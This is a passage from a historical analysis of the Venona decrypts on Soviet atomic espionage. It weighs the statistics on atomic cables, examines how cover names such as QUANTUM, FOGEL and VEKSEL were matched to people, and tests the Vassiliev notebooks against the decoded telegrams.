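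These cables date two recruitments to within a few weeks. Both began with an opportunity that Moscow had not created, because Hall volunteered and the Army happened to post Greenglass to Los Alamos. The cables are therefore much better evidence of when the KGB succeeded there than of when it was trying to recruit sources.

### Moscow's side in 1945

There are fewer cables from New York after January 1945, when Greenglass came home on leave with a hand-drawn plan of the laboratory. By chance, Moscow's telegrams to New York are readable from soon afterwards, so the record for that spring includes its orders and assessments for the first time.

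Several of the decrypted orders refer to older instructions. On 20 February Moscow asked what New York had done about an order of 12 October. On 21 March it wanted an agent called HURON to go to Chicago as soon as possible to renew contact with a source called VEKSEL, and it had evidently asked for this before. The same telegram names two scientists on the atomic project who interested Moscow. Using the decrypted orders to date Moscow's demands would therefore place those demands months too late.

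Moscow's evaluations came even later. On 31 March 1945 Moscow Center gave its opinion of Fuchs's papers on what was probably the gaseous diffusion plant, listing them under numbers such as 5/46 and 7/83. Benson thinks the first figure is the month a package was sent. If so, these papers were sent in May and July 1944, and New York waited eight to ten months for an opinion on them. Moscow's praise in the spring of 1945 is therefore evidence of what the station had collected the previous summer. On 10 April Moscow sent a telegram praising Fuchs's information on the bomb and, according to the NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), added that his latest report contained New York's first information on electromagnetic separation.

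On 26 May the Soviet station in New York forwarded Hall's list of the project's sites, which included a place near Carlsbad, New Mexico, for "practical testing". The Americans tested their bomb in New Mexico seven weeks later.

Moscow reprimanded the New York station on 5 July. After an incident involving a young physicist who worked with Hall, Moscow wanted the station to treat Hall as compromised. It blamed the "completely unsatisfactory work" of Anatoly Yakovlev, the officer in charge of the atomic agents. It told the station to find safe apartments near the atomic sites and to telegraph a report of every meeting with an atomic agent at once, then send a detailed account by post. If New York obeyed, its atomic telegrams became more frequent from that month whether or not the agents produced more, and nearly all of those telegrams are unreadable.

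### Did atomic cables become more common?

The share of translated cables that concern atomic espionage is a better measure of change over time than their number, because the codebreakers read twice as many New York cables from 1944 as from 1943. By number, the cables in this sequence are sparse in 1943, steady in early 1944 and much more frequent that autumn.

The number of 1944 translations about atomic espionage depends on which ones are included. Benson's chapter has 17 New York translations from that year with a clear atomic connection. Adding two he left out, about the KGB's attempts to trace Fuchs through his sister, and one on Fuchs from November in the NSA booklet brings the total to 20. Cables about Rosenberg's other business, such as cameras, radar and naval guns, do not belong in the total. Nor can the 49 translations in the NSA's first public release be used as the count, because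 they cover the Rosenbergs as well as the Manhattan Project.

| Lane and year | Translations | Atomic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Moscow, 1942 | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| New York to Moscow, 1943 | 205 | 5 | 2.4% |
| New York to Moscow, 1944 | 418 | about 20 | 4.8% |
| New York to Moscow, 1945 | 51 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Moscow to New York, 1945 | 68 | 6 | 8.8% |

The share of translations that are atomic cables doubled from 1943 to 1944, but the numbers are small. If the 25 atomic cables were scattered at random over the 623 translations, with no real difference between the years, a split at least as lopsided as 5 and 20 would occur about one time in five. That is too often for most statisticians to consider the increase demonstrated.

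The result depends on what counts as one cable. The total of five for 1943 counts the three parts of QUANTUM's report as three cables, because each has its own serial number and Benson based his statistics on serial numbers. If the report counts as one cable, the 1943 total falls to three, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about 4 percent of the time. A researcher who counted this way could publish the rise as statistically significant.

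Neither version of the test is really valid, because both assume that the cables are independent of each other. All the KGB's atomic cables from 1943 stem from one man's visit to Washington. At least eight of the 20 from 1944 are about Fuchs, and the station sent some of those only because it had lost contact with him and was explaining why. Counting sources instead of cables partly avoids this problem. The New York cables show one atomic source in 1943 (QUANTUM) and four in 1944 (Fuchs, FOGEL, Hall and Greenglass). If five sources were spread at random among the translations, one or none would fall in 1943 almost half the time.

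The poorer state of the 1943 translations probably exaggerates the difference as well. The codebook of that period was harder to reconstruct, and an atomic cable with enough gaps is hard to tell from any other. Benson recognized No. 961 as atomic only because the telegram that followed it was partly legible. When he counted a cable as atomic because of a cover name, he likewise relied on other cables that gave the name context, and most of those date from 1944.

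The number of atomic cables therefore cannot establish that the KGB's effort grew between 1943 and 1944. The contents of the cables are better evidence that its results grew, since they record two new sources at Los Alamos within a few weeks.

### The silence before June 1943

None of the 57 translated telegrams that the KGB's New York station sent between January 1942 and May 1943 is on Benson's list of atomic cables. It is unclear whether this is enough to conclude that the station was not yet writing about the bomb.

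If atomic cables had made up 2.4 percent of the traffic all along, as they did among the translations for 1943, the chance of finding none in 57 would be (1 − 5/205)^57, or about 24 percent. Adding the 18 readable telegrams from Moscow to New York for 1942, which also don't mention the bomb, lowers the chance to about 16 percent. At the higher 1944 share, the chance of finding none in the 57 cables alone would be only about 6 percent. The absence of atomic cables is therefore some evidence that the New York station wrote about the bomb less often in 1942 than in 1944, when there was far more to report, but only weak evidence that it wrote nothing about the bomb in 1942.

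Clustering makes the gap even weaker evidence of inactivity. The 2.4 percent comes from a single episode, and if such episodes turned up once in every 205 translations, a batch of 57 would contain none about three times in four. The readable cables are also clustered, with 31 of the 57 from May 1943 and only three from the previous four months, so they cover just a few stretches of the period. Benson thought the KGB had likely been working against American atomic research since at least 1942, and he attributed the gap to the shortage of readable messages.

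The rate of atomic cables at one KGB station, or in one year, is a poor guide to the rate in another, because stations had different jobs and may have used different channels for sensitive matters. The codebreakers translated 120 telegrams that the San Francisco station sent in 1943 and 1944. Many are about sailors deserting from Soviet ships, and Benson lists none as atomic. At New York's 1943 rate, a set of that size would contain no atomic cables only about one time in twenty. That difference may not mean the KGB had little interest in the Berkeley laboratory across the bay, since Benson's examples of important matters missing from Venona's atomic record include Steve Nelson and Haakon Chevalier, two West Coast figures whom he connects with the KGB but could not find in the traffic at all.

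Where other evidence exists, it usually shows that a person began spying before their first appearance in the cables. Rosenberg first appears on 5 May 1944, already recommending a recruit, and Benson remarks that "we arrive in the middle of the story". Fuchs appears in New York in February 1944, two and a half years after the London cable.

### After January 1945

The apparent fall is easier to explain than the apparent rise, because far fewer New York cables were translated for 1945 than for 1944. The number of translations drops from 418 to 51, while the number of atomic cables among them drops from about 20 to three. At the 1944 share, 51 translations should contain between two and three atomic cables, which is close to the actual count. This does not prove that the effort stayed level, since three cables are too few to detect even a large change.

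The few periods of readable traffic from later in 1945 all show continuing interest. In the one week of September for which London's KGB traffic is readable, Moscow told the station that documents on ENORMOZ from a source called TINA were of great interest, and that she should be instructed not to discuss the work with her husband. On 27 November the San Francisco station reported that a contact could get atomic information that a professor had left out of his book. By then the bomb was public knowledge, and the pads with duplicate pages had almost run out. The cables alone cannot show whether Soviet atomic espionage in the United States shrank, held steady or grew after that.

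## How cover names were matched to people, and the mistakes

A count of the atomic sources in the cables depends on who each cover name referred to, and the codebreakers could rarely work that out alone. They found the clues, and FBI agents or British security officers then looked for a person who matched them.

Cover names were easiest to match when the KGB had used the person's real name first. A station that wanted to recruit someone usually had to give Moscow the person's name so that Moscow could run a check. On 12 November 1944 the KGB's New York station named Theodore Hall in full and described him as a furrier's son, 19 years old, with a Harvard degree. The telegram also named his friend Saville Sax, mentioned Sax's mother, and reported that a KGB contact called BEK had met Hall. In January 1945 New York told Moscow that it was checking MLAD ("young"), STAR and STAR's mother, and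 that only BEK had seen MLAD. The shared details link MLAD to Hall and STAR to Sax, and few other matches were as simple.

Where the KGB gave no real name, investigators had to work from details about a person's job, family and travel. On 27 November 1944 the KGB's New York station reported that LIBERAL's wife was called Ethel, was 29 and had been married for five years. All of this fits Ethel Rosenberg, who was born in 1915 and married in 1939.

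Telegrams that changed cover names were especially useful because analysts who knew that REST had become CHARLES, for example, could combine the clues about both names. New York sent Moscow 22 changes on 2 September 1944 and 27 more on 5 October. But the changes could also mislead. HURON became ERNEST in October, but the following February Moscow ordered that HURON keep his old name and that another agent, ERIE, become ERNEST instead, so ERNEST refers to different men before and after that order. Re-used names could also cause confusion. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) lists four people who were "Smith" at one time or another.

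Translators recorded the results in footnotes with a few standard grades. They might give a name flatly, put "probably" or "possibly" in front of it, or write "unidentified covername". They seldom gave reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether a "probably" rests on one clue or ten. (The letters A to D in the translations have nothing to do with identity. They show how sure the translators were of a doubtful word.)

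The footnotes also went out of date. The CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957* warns that a name marked as unidentified in one translation may be identified in a later one. Benson found final versions that still had "probably X" after analysts had settled on someone else. The best guide was a set of three "Black Books", in which the staff typed every cover name by lane and wrote the real name beside it by hand when they learned it. A colleague, Mildred Hayes, saved the books when the program closed.

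### How the clues led to Fuchs

In August 1949 an analyst named Howse alerted GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, to a group of telegrams about REST and his courier. The two men were passing on scientific secrets, some of them atomic, and Howse thought that one or both might be British. Taken together, the telegrams of 1944 contained these clues to REST's identity:

- He had come to the United States with the British atomic mission.
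- He specialized in the diffusion method of separating uranium.
- In June he handed over the third part of a report numbered MSN-12, on fluctuations in a diffusion plant.
- He had a married sister in the United States, whom the KGB's courier visited.
- He left New York that summer.

The first clue alone narrowed the search to a small group. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, recalled in his memoir *The FBI-KGB War* (1986) that Klaus Fuchs had written the report. Lamphere also found Fuchs's name in the FBI's files, in a captured German police record of communists and in the address book of a man arrested in Canada after Gouzenko's defection. Other people had copies of the report, so writing it did not prove that Fuchs had passed it on. But he also had a sister in Massachusetts, Kristel Heineman, and had left New York for Los Alamos in August.

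According to the telegram of 9 February 1944, REST had arrived in September, but Fuchs reached the United States in December 1943. An investigator who required every detail to match would have wrongly ruled Fuchs out over this one discrepancy.

Fuchs confessed after British interrogators questioned him. According to Coldspur, investigators confirmed his identity and that of the British diplomat Donald Maclean through facts about their lives and movements. Fuchs appears in at least ten telegrams between New York and Moscow, so investigators had an unusual number of such facts.

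### How many cover names have a person attached

Howard Vincent, who wrote a study of Venona for the NSA, counted the cover names on each lane at the end of the project. The main results were as follows:

| Service and lane | Identified | Unidentified | Identified, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York | 221 | 322 | 41 |
| KGB, San Francisco | 67 | 75 | 47 |
| KGB, Washington | 7 | 8 | 47 |
| KGB, Mexico City | 44 | 52 | 46 |
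| KGB, London | 13 | 11 | 54 |
| GRU, New York | 17 | 31 | 35 |
| GRU, Washington | 17 | 53 | 24 |
| GRU, London | 28 | 45 | 38 |

Benson tried several times to repeat the count but got a different answer each time, so he used Vincent's figures. These figures leave out cover names for places and organizations but include those for public figures and many Soviet officers. The high percentage for the KGB in London means little, because it comes from one week of traffic. Benson thought that full coverage of London would add at least 150 names.

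Many of the 322 unidentified names on the New York lane probably did not belong to American spies. By Benson's count, 103 of the 221 identified names there belonged to Americans who secretly worked for the KGB. At the same proportion, the unidentified names would represent about 150 agents. Benson suggested a lower figure of 100 for the unidentified agents on all the American lanes, in addition to the 145 American agents of the KGB and GRU he had found in the cables under cover names or real names. He did not explain the figure of 100, and he warned that a good estimate would require putting all the names and messages into a database.

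Most of the unidentified cover names on the American lanes occur three times or fewer. When a name appears only twice, in telegrams full of gaps, investigators have very little to match to a person. Several of the atomic cover names appear this rarely, and analysts and historians made most of their mistakes with them.

### QUANTUM

QUANTUM was the source of the first atomic telegrams from New York, in June 1943. Early translations gave the date of his meeting with Soviet officials, 14 June, but not the city. Alec Hobart, a British codebreaker, later recovered the cover name CARTHAGE, which stood for Washington. In 1979 someone concluded that QUANTUM was Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on the wartime reactor project in Canada and defected to the Soviet Union in 1950. Pontecorvo was in the United States on 14 June 1943, and probably in Washington. Benson's account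 of this period is partly censored, so it is not clear who made the identification.

Benson accepted without qualification that QUANTUM was Pontecorvo, although the NSA's last translation, from October 1979, still listed QUANTUM as unidentified. The evidence was thin, since many physicists had reason to visit Washington during the war. The identification also conveniently explained why QUANTUM soon vanishes from the cables, because Pontecorvo spent most of his time in Canada and nobody can read the KGB and GRU traffic between Ottawa and Moscow.

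Historians who have used the Vassiliev notebooks now identify QUANTUM as Boris Podolsky, a Russian-born theoretical physicist who wrote a famous 1935 paper on quantum mechanics with Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen. The notebooks do not state this outright, but they record that Podolsky approached the Soviet embassy and offered to go to the Soviet Union to work on uranium-235, and they separately describe QUANTUM making similar proposals to KGB officers posing as diplomats. The Wilson Center considers the match sufficient. The identification is still an inference, but it is based on an unusual offer and not only on where Podolsky was.

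A profile of Podolsky by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives a simpler reason for QUANTUM's disappearance. The KGB wanted him to obtain experimental data from the Manhattan Project, but he wanted to return to Russia and become a leading theorist there. They parted in November 1943.

The new identification changes what the June telegrams show. Pontecorvo would have been a source inside the Allied program, but Podolsky never worked on the Manhattan Project, and the museum cannot say how he learned about uranium separation. It suggests he may have advised the scientists at Columbia on gaseous diffusion. However, the readable part of the telegram describes repeated distillation, a different method, so he may have worked out at least some of the information himself. In that case he would not count as an atomic source in the sense used here.

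### FOGEL, later PERS

FOGEL supplied a report on ENORMOZ in February 1944 and two plans of a plant that June. The cables contain almost nothing about the source's life, and Benson did not know whether FOGEL was a man or a woman.

In May 1999 Nicholas Farrell, drawing on work by the intelligence writer Nigel West, named Rudolf Peierls as the spy in the London magazine *The Spectator*. Peierls, a German-born physicist who died in 1995, had brought Fuchs into the British bomb project. He had worked on diffusion in New York in early 1944, so he could have seen such plans. The physicists Richard Dalitz and Norman Dombey defended him in print within months. One obstacle to Farrell's claim was a telegram of December 1944 in which PERS appears close to "Camp-1". Peierls was by then at Los Alamos, which the KGB called Camp-2. Farrell also took TINA, the London source of 1945, for Peierls's wife.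 Historians now identify TINA as Melita Norwood, a secretary to one of the directors of the British atomic project.

The notebooks identify FOGEL as Russell McNutt, the engineer at Kellex. *8 Spies Who Leaked Atomic Bomb Intelligence to the Soviets* (Pruitt, 2021) adds that the KGB pressed McNutt to accept a transfer to Oak Ridge and that he refused. That request probably explains the mention of Camp-1, which Benson could not identify.

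The FBI questioned McNutt because he was a friend of Julius Rosenberg, but the historian Harvey Klehr told Pruitt that agents never suspected him of spying. The codebreakers knew that a source with the cover name FOGEL had supplied plans of a plant. But no readable telegram proposes McNutt's recruitment under his real name, as the November 1944 telegram does for Hall, so nobody identified him as FOGEL until Vassiliev's notes became available.

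### HURON and ERIE

HURON and ERIE were two unidentified agents whom New York proposed to transfer together to a new handler. Benson suggested that they were Morris and Lona Cohen, a married couple who worked for the KGB. Lona Cohen collected material from agents in New Mexico, yet no one had found a cover name for her or her husband in the cables.

According to the notebooks, HURON was Byron Darling and ERIE was Paul Nahin. A Soviet officer's report from late 1944 describes Darling as a physicist with a doctorate who worked on synthetic rubber and had come to the KGB through the Communist Party.

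A decrypted cable from March 1945 should have raised doubts that HURON was either of the Cohens. In it, Moscow wanted HURON to go to Chicago and renew his acquaintance with a man who was working on ENORMOZ. This task would be natural for a physicist with friends in the laboratories but strange for either of the Cohens. The NSA deleted the man's name from the translated text but left it in the title, so the Wilson Center could identify him as someone called Goldsmith. His appearance in the cable shows only that the KGB wanted to approach him.

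### VEKSEL

In the same telegram, the KGB told New York to send HURON to Chicago to re-establish contact with VEKSEL, who analysts thought was possibly J. Robert Oppenheimer. If the analysts were right, the KGB believed it had once been in touch with the scientific head of Los Alamos.

The case for identifying VEKSEL as Oppenheimer rests on a telegram of 26 May 1945 that passed on Hall's list of atomic sites. The list named VEKSEL as director of the RESERVATION, where the main practical research was going on. The RESERVATION was probably Los Alamos, which Oppenheimer directed.

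The case for the physicist Enrico Fermi starts with Chicago. Oppenheimer spent most of his time at Los Alamos or Berkeley, but Fermi had built the first reactor in Chicago. Several passages in the notebooks also connect Fermi with HURON:

- In November 1943 Moscow reminded New York that HURON knew Fermi personally.
- On 19 March 1945, two days before the telegram about VEKSEL, Kvasnikov wrote that he planned to cultivate Fermi through HURON and, separately, to look for a way to approach Oppenheimer through Nahin.
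- In April the New York station reported that HURON had written neither to Goldsmith nor to Fermi.

The notebooks list VEKTOR ("vector") as a cover name for Fermi but do not contain VEKSEL. The Wilson Center suggests that the codebreakers got one word of the codebook slightly wrong. This is plausible because *veksel* (a bill of exchange) and *vektor* are close together in a Russian dictionary, and the KGB codebook of those years was in alphabetical order.

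The May telegram is hard to reconcile with the view that VEKSEL was Fermi, since Fermi never ran Los Alamos. The Wilson Center's explanation is that Fermi had moved there by then and a KGB officer assumed that such a famous man must be in charge. Another sign that the KGB was confused about Oppenheimer makes this more plausible. In December 1944, after Greenglass reported that Oppenheimer was working at Los Alamos, the KGB's New York station asked Moscow whether it had any information about him. VEKSEL is much more likely to have been Fermi than Oppenheimer. Whoever he was, the KGB wanted to reach him, and nothing in these telegrams shows that he gave it anything.

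### RAMSAY and the unnamed professor

Analysts were unsure whether RAMSAY was a cover name or the real surname of the physicist Norman Ramsey. In the notebooks it is a cover name for Clarence Hiskey, the GRU's chemist in Chicago. That identification better explains the New York station's plan in May 1944 to reach RAMSAY through the wife of a party leader in Chicago.

The "progressive professor" at the Berkeley laboratory, whom the GRU mentioned in August 1943, is still publicly unidentified because the NSA deleted his name. The Wilson Center notes that "Lawrence" would fit the blank space and that Ernest Lawrence directed the laboratory, but also that he was apolitical and nobody regarded him as a progressive. His politics are a good reason to doubt the match, and the width of a deletion is poor evidence for it.

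### The critics' case

Walter and Miriam Schneir argued in a well-known 1960s book that the Rosenbergs were innocent. After the first Venona release they accepted that Julius had spied, but they still objected to how historians used the cables. In a long 1999 review in *The Nation*, they argued that readers could easily get a distorted picture from such fragmentary texts and that matching cover names to people was less certain than historians made it sound.

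The Schneirs drew on a February 1956 memorandum by Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official who advised against using the translations in court. The codebreakers had warned the FBI that they might later have to revise almost anything in a translation. Belmont also described how the FBI had once settled on the wrong man for ANTENNA. The suspect, Joseph Weichbrod, was about the right age, had a communist background, had worked for the Army Signal Corps and had a wife named Ethel. Further investigation led agents to Julius Rosenberg. The seemingly specific clues about LIBERAL's wife therefore fitted at least two couples in part.

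Identifications can also be circular. The FBI drew many of its candidates from people whom former spies had already accused. If agents matched a cover name to a man because Elizabeth Bentley had named him, the cable is not independent proof that she told the truth. For example, the Wilson Center's entry for SALESMAN lists him as "likely" Harry Kagan because the notebooks describe a man with a particular job at the Soviet purchasing commission, and Bentley had said that Kagan did that job. The match is reasonable, but it adds little to her testimony about him.

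Victor Navasky, the longtime editor of *The Nation*, objected that a list of 349 people Haynes and Klehr had compiled from Venona unfairly implied that all of them were spies. Veterans of the codebreaking project had a similar worry. Benson acknowledged that the KGB sometimes discussed recruiting a person, but there was no sign that it did so. In a few cases, he could not tell whether an American was secretly helping a KGB officer or just talking to someone he took for a Soviet journalist or consul. But he thought most cases were fairly clear, because the KGB described the person as a party member who was eager to help and had been recommended by other agents.

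### How the identifications held up

Investigators traced Fuchs through the telegrams before he confessed, and the KGB itself named Hall, so the charge of circularity does not fit the main atomic cases. For the cables as a whole, Vassiliev's notebooks provide a better test than critics or defenders had in the 1990s, because he copied real names from the KGB's own files. The Wilson Center found that the notebooks and the Venona translations agree on the person behind nearly 200 cover names. The notebooks correct four identifications, about 2 percent of the cases where both sources name someone, and supply more than 60 that the codebreakers lacked.

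That figure is probably too favorable as a guide to disputed cases. The names that agree may include many Soviet officers, who were easier to identify than American agents, and people who do not appear in Vassiliev's notes remain untested. Nor does the figure cover guesses that analysts or outside writers made elsewhere, such as the one about the Cohens. The record for atomic cover names is much more mixed:

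| Cover name | Identification before 2009 | Basis | Identification since the notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST, CHARLES | Klaus Fuchs | Many clues, then a confession | Same |
| GUS, ARNO | Harry Gold | Confession | Same |
| KALIBR | David Greenglass | Confession | Same |
| LIBERAL | Julius Rosenberg | Family details, testimony | Same |
| MLAD | Theodore Hall | Real name in a telegram | Same |
| QUANTUM | Bruno Pontecorvo | Date and city | Boris Podolsky (inferred) |
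| FOGEL, PERS | Rudolf Peierls (press claim; the NSA had no name) | Access to plant designs | Russell McNutt |
| HURON, ERIE | Morris and Lona Cohen | Benson's guess | Byron Darling and Paul Nahin |
| VEKSEL | J. Robert Oppenheimer | One telegram | Enrico Fermi (inferred) |
| RAMSAY | Norman Ramsey | Surname | Clarence Hiskey |

The identifications that held up were all supported by a confession, courtroom testimony or a real name. The rest depended on a few telegrams and a plausible candidate. Analysts had warned readers about most of the names that failed by marking them "possibly" or the equivalent, but Benson gave Pontecorvo's name without any such warning.

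Most of the wrong candidates were already famous. They included leading physicists, a defector and a pair of couriers. Apart from Fermi, the people who replaced them were less prominent, and few historians had heard of McNutt and Darling, who were industrial employees. Such guesses tend to make Soviet atomic espionage seem to have reached higher into the project than it did.

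## The Vassiliev notebooks on Moscow's orders and agents

Alexander Vassiliev's notebooks corrected several of these guesses, but they are even more useful for dating Soviet interest in the bomb, because they include Moscow's side of the correspondence. Only six of the telegrams Moscow sent to the KGB's New York station in 1943 and 1944 are readable, and none contains a new atomic order. Vassiliev's notes on the KGB's "Enormous" file include at least ten dated messages about the bomb that Moscow sent to New York in those two years.

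### How the notes were made

Vassiliev left the KGB in 1990 to become a journalist. A few years later the Russian foreign intelligence service, one of the KGB's successors, agreed to help with a series of books, each by a serving or retired KGB officer and a Western author. Haynes and Klehr (2009) explain in *Introduction, Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks* that the service showed him the first "Enormous" volume, many operational files from KGB stations, and the personal files of some officers and sources. He could copy passages word for word, but only for his own use. A committee of senior officers checked the summaries he wrote for his co-author, Allen Weinstein, but not his notebooks, which therefore contain names that the service did not mean to publish.

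The American publisher, Crown, ran into financial trouble and cancelled the contract in 1995, and the service became less enthusiastic about the project. Communist officers threatened Vassiliev. He left for London in 1996, when a communist looked likely to win the Russian presidency. Vassiliev feared a search at the airport, so he left the notebooks with friends in Moscow and took only computer disks.

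Accounts conflict about when Vassiliev got his notebooks back, so their whereabouts in 2001 and 2002 are uncertain. Haynes and Klehr write that his friends sent them to him by courier in 2001. According to *“Gorsky’s List” (II)*, an essay on a website that defends the accused spy Alger Hiss, Vassiliev told a pretrial hearing in London on 16 April 2002 that they were still in Moscow.

In 2006 a group of historians, archivists and intelligence professionals spent a day in Washington examining the notebooks and questioning Vassiliev about them. They all agreed that the material was genuine, although they could not compare it with the originals. Haynes and Klehr helped arrange the translation and then wrote a book with Vassiliev, so they have a stake in whether the notebooks are genuine.

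### The objections

Nobody outside Russia can check Vassiliev's notes against the files. The Russian service decided which files he saw, and he decided which pages to copy. *Translation of original notes from KGB archival files* (Vassiliev, 2007) cites about 140 of at least 518 pages in the "Enormous" volume, starting with page 25. The first 24 pages may well hold earlier news from London, so the earliest item in the notes, from 24 November 1941, is not necessarily the earliest in the file.

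He also condensed much of what he read. He put quotation marks around passages he copied and usually put his own summaries in square brackets. Haynes and Klehr concede that he sometimes forgot to mark where a quotation ended and could not always remember what a cryptic phrase meant, but they consider the errors minor. *Alexander Vassiliev*, a page on the same pro-Hiss website, criticizes him as an untrained researcher who often copied only the documents that caught his eye. It also reports that the Russian historian Svetlana Chervonnaya found an April 1942 KGB paper whose meaning his notes had distorted, and that other historians repeated the mistake.

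The most bitter dispute has been about Hiss, a State Department official convicted of perjury in 1950 for denying that he had passed documents to a Soviet agent. John Lowenthal, a lawyer who often defended Hiss, wrote that Vassiliev, if he was honest, would admit he had never seen Hiss's name in connection with Soviet intelligence. Vassiliev sued Lowenthal's publisher for libel. He gave the court notes that contain Hiss's name, including notes on a list of exposed agents written by Anatoly Gorsky, a former KGB station chief. But according to Chervonnaya, in *The Vassiliev Notebooks*, he testified that he had seen no document stating directly that Hiss was the agent called ALES. In 2003 the jury found that Lowenthal's remark was fair comment. That defense protects an opinion that someone could honestly hold, so the jury did not have to decide whether the notes were accurate.

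Chervonnaya also found a problem with the date of Gorsky's list. The photocopy that first circulated among historians had "Dec. 1948" at the bottom and lacked the opening lines. A better scan has 23 December 1949 at the top, which fits the contents better. The dispute about Hiss has little bearing on the atomic file, but this error matters because other dates that appear only once in the notebooks could also be a year out. It is safest to check them against other evidence.

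### The notebooks compared with the cables

Vassiliev's notes for late 1944 can be checked against the Venona translations. The first of two good test cases is No. 1585, the New York telegram that reported Theodore Hall's offer. The translation in the Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1944* and Vassiliev's version agree on Hall's age, his father's trade, his Harvard degree, his union work and his friend Saville Sax's advice to hand over his report. The translation is headed 12 November, but the station's own date at the foot is 11 November, as in Vassiliev's version.

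The two versions differ in ways that favor the notebook. The translators marked the signature as missing, while Vassiliev names the sender as Leonid Kvasnikov, the head of atomic work in New York. In the translation, the KGB contact BEK visited Hall, but in the notebook Hall visited BEK. BEK's own long report, which Vassiliev copied from elsewhere in the file, confirms the notebook's account. Hall had gone to a company that distributed Soviet films and asked whom he could talk to about a military matter. The director sent him to BEK, who wrote for a Russian-language newspaper, and Hall then visited BEK at home. Russian shows who did what to whom mainly by word endings, so the codebreakers could easily have reversed visitor and host.

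The second case is No. 1773, which reported that David Greenglass was willing to help. According to the translation, the Los Alamos authorities were openly trying to keep information from the Russians, which had upset the "progressive" workers. The next 17 code groups are missing, and the text resumes with Greenglass's plan to be in New York in mid-January. In Vassiliev's notes, the sentence between these passages reports that Greenglass knew people who thought their main ally, the Soviet Union, should be told about the work.

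The sentence fits the gap in both meaning and length. The Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Transcribed* gives the Russian text, which has 18 words. That is about right for 17 code groups, although a group could also stand for a phrase or a punctuation mark. Vassiliev copied the telegram from two different KGB files, and both versions include the sentence. The codebreakers had classed the gap as unrecoverable, so he cannot have taken the words from them. But there is nothing to check the words against, and a forger could have invented a sentence that fitted, so the text on either side of the gap is a better test.

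Both versions in the notebook are paraphrases of the telegrams. Kvasnikov wrote in the first person that he would have to draw up a questionnaire, whereas in the notes "Anton", his cover name, "intends" to do so. Staff in Moscow had probably rewritten incoming telegrams as reports for the file, which Vassiliev then copied. The Wilson Center therefore goes too far, at least for these two telegrams, in describing some passages in the notebooks as the complete text of cables that Venona only partly decoded. Vassiliev sometimes shortened the text further. The decrypted text of No. 1606, from the same November, has a gap of 40 groups just as the station starts to explain why it had thought that Klaus Fuchs was in Britain, and Vassiliev's brief summary omits the explanation.

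These matches are also less independent than they look, because Vassiliev could in principle have seen the published Venona translations. He was still working in the archive in July 1995, when the NSA published its first Venona release, which was devoted to atomic espionage.

According to the translation of telegram No. 1796, sent on 20 December 1944, an agent called BIR needed at least a month to establish himself in a "new place". The translators knew nothing else about him and guessed that the message concerned Mexican visas. A KGB report of August 1945 in Vassiliev's notes records that BIR took a job at the ENORMOZ plant at "Camp-1" (Oak Ridge) on KGB orders and went there at the end of December 1944. Nobody could have worked this out from the translation, and the telegram's connection to atomic espionage went unrecognized.

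Matches like these make it very unlikely that Vassiliev invented his material. The Russian service also had the original telegrams, so the matches do not rule out that it planted a false document among the real ones. But it is hard to see why the service would have forged page after page about its own failures and then forbidden him to publish most of the names, when leaving papers out would have been far easier.

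A match also cannot show that the KGB was right, because a telegram and a note on that telegram are a single source. For example, according to the KGB's file, Fuchs went to the United States in early November 1943, but he arrived in December.

### Orders and sources, 1941 to 1943

The notes begin with gossip that reached the KGB from Columbia University in late 1941. On 24 November the New York station reported that the chemist Harold Urey and two British scientists were in London working on an explosive so powerful that an aircraft would need to fly more than 200 miles to get clear. Moscow Center guessed that the substance was uranium-235 and told the London station to check through John Cairncross. The London station replied in December that Urey had come in connection with uranium-235, but Cairncross could not find out the purpose of his visit.

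According to a KGB report of August 1945, Cairncross supplied the first documents on the subject at the end of 1941, later than the September date in OSTI's history. The report may be imprecise, or the earlier news may be in the 24 pages that Vassiliev did not copy.

Moscow's first detailed order followed a conversation in New York. In March 1942 a KGB courier with the cover name CHAP ran into Clarence Hiskey, whom he knew from the University of Wisconsin. Hiskey walked him to the subway and asked him to imagine a bomb that would destroy the entire city. When CHAP scoffed, Hiskey lost his temper and said that he was working on such a bomb, that it was radioactive, and that the Germans were far ahead. Then he had second thoughts and swore CHAP to secrecy. The New York station telegraphed the story to Moscow on 1 April.

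Moscow Center answered four days later. It thought that Hiskey was right about the research but exaggerated what it had achieved, and it asked New York seven questions:

1. How were the Americans separating uranium-235, in the laboratory and in factories?
2. How far had research on a uranium bomb got?
3. Who was designing the bomb's casing, and where?
4. How would the bomb be set off?
5. How did the Americans protect workers from radioactivity?
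6. What was known about German work, and in what respect was it ahead?
7. What was known about moving from the laboratory to industrial production?

Whoever wrote this list already understood the problem fairly well. The telegrams of 1 and 5 April 1942 also explain part of the silence in Venona. They show that New York and Moscow were writing about the bomb by that spring, although none of the readable telegrams between them from that year mentions it. Moscow had only asked for information, however, and did not assign anyone new to the subject. CHAP had dinner with Hiskey later that month and, as instructed, did not bring it up. Vassiliev's notes contain no further message from Moscow to New York about the bomb until July 1943, fifteen months later. He copied too few pages to prove that Moscow sent nothing in between, but when New York wrote about atomic matters on 8 May 1943, it had only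 QUANTUM to report on.

That letter of May 1943 also helps explain the first atomic telegrams in Venona. QUANTUM had visited the KGB in April and refused to give his findings to anyone but GRANDFATHER, evidently the ambassador. Because GRANDFATHER was about to go home, New York planned to collect the papers through his deputy. According to the decrypted telegram of 21 June, the deputy, Andrei Gromyko, received QUANTUM as planned. The KGB had been dealing with QUANTUM for at least two months before he appears in Venona.

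London mattered more in this period. On 28 November 1942 Moscow ordered the head of the London station to get more material on uranium immediately and to work on it personally. The top Soviet leadership, which the KGB called the "echelon", was interested and meant to make a decision "of national importance". Moscow wanted the results of the past year's experiments, details of military uses and news of a plant's construction.

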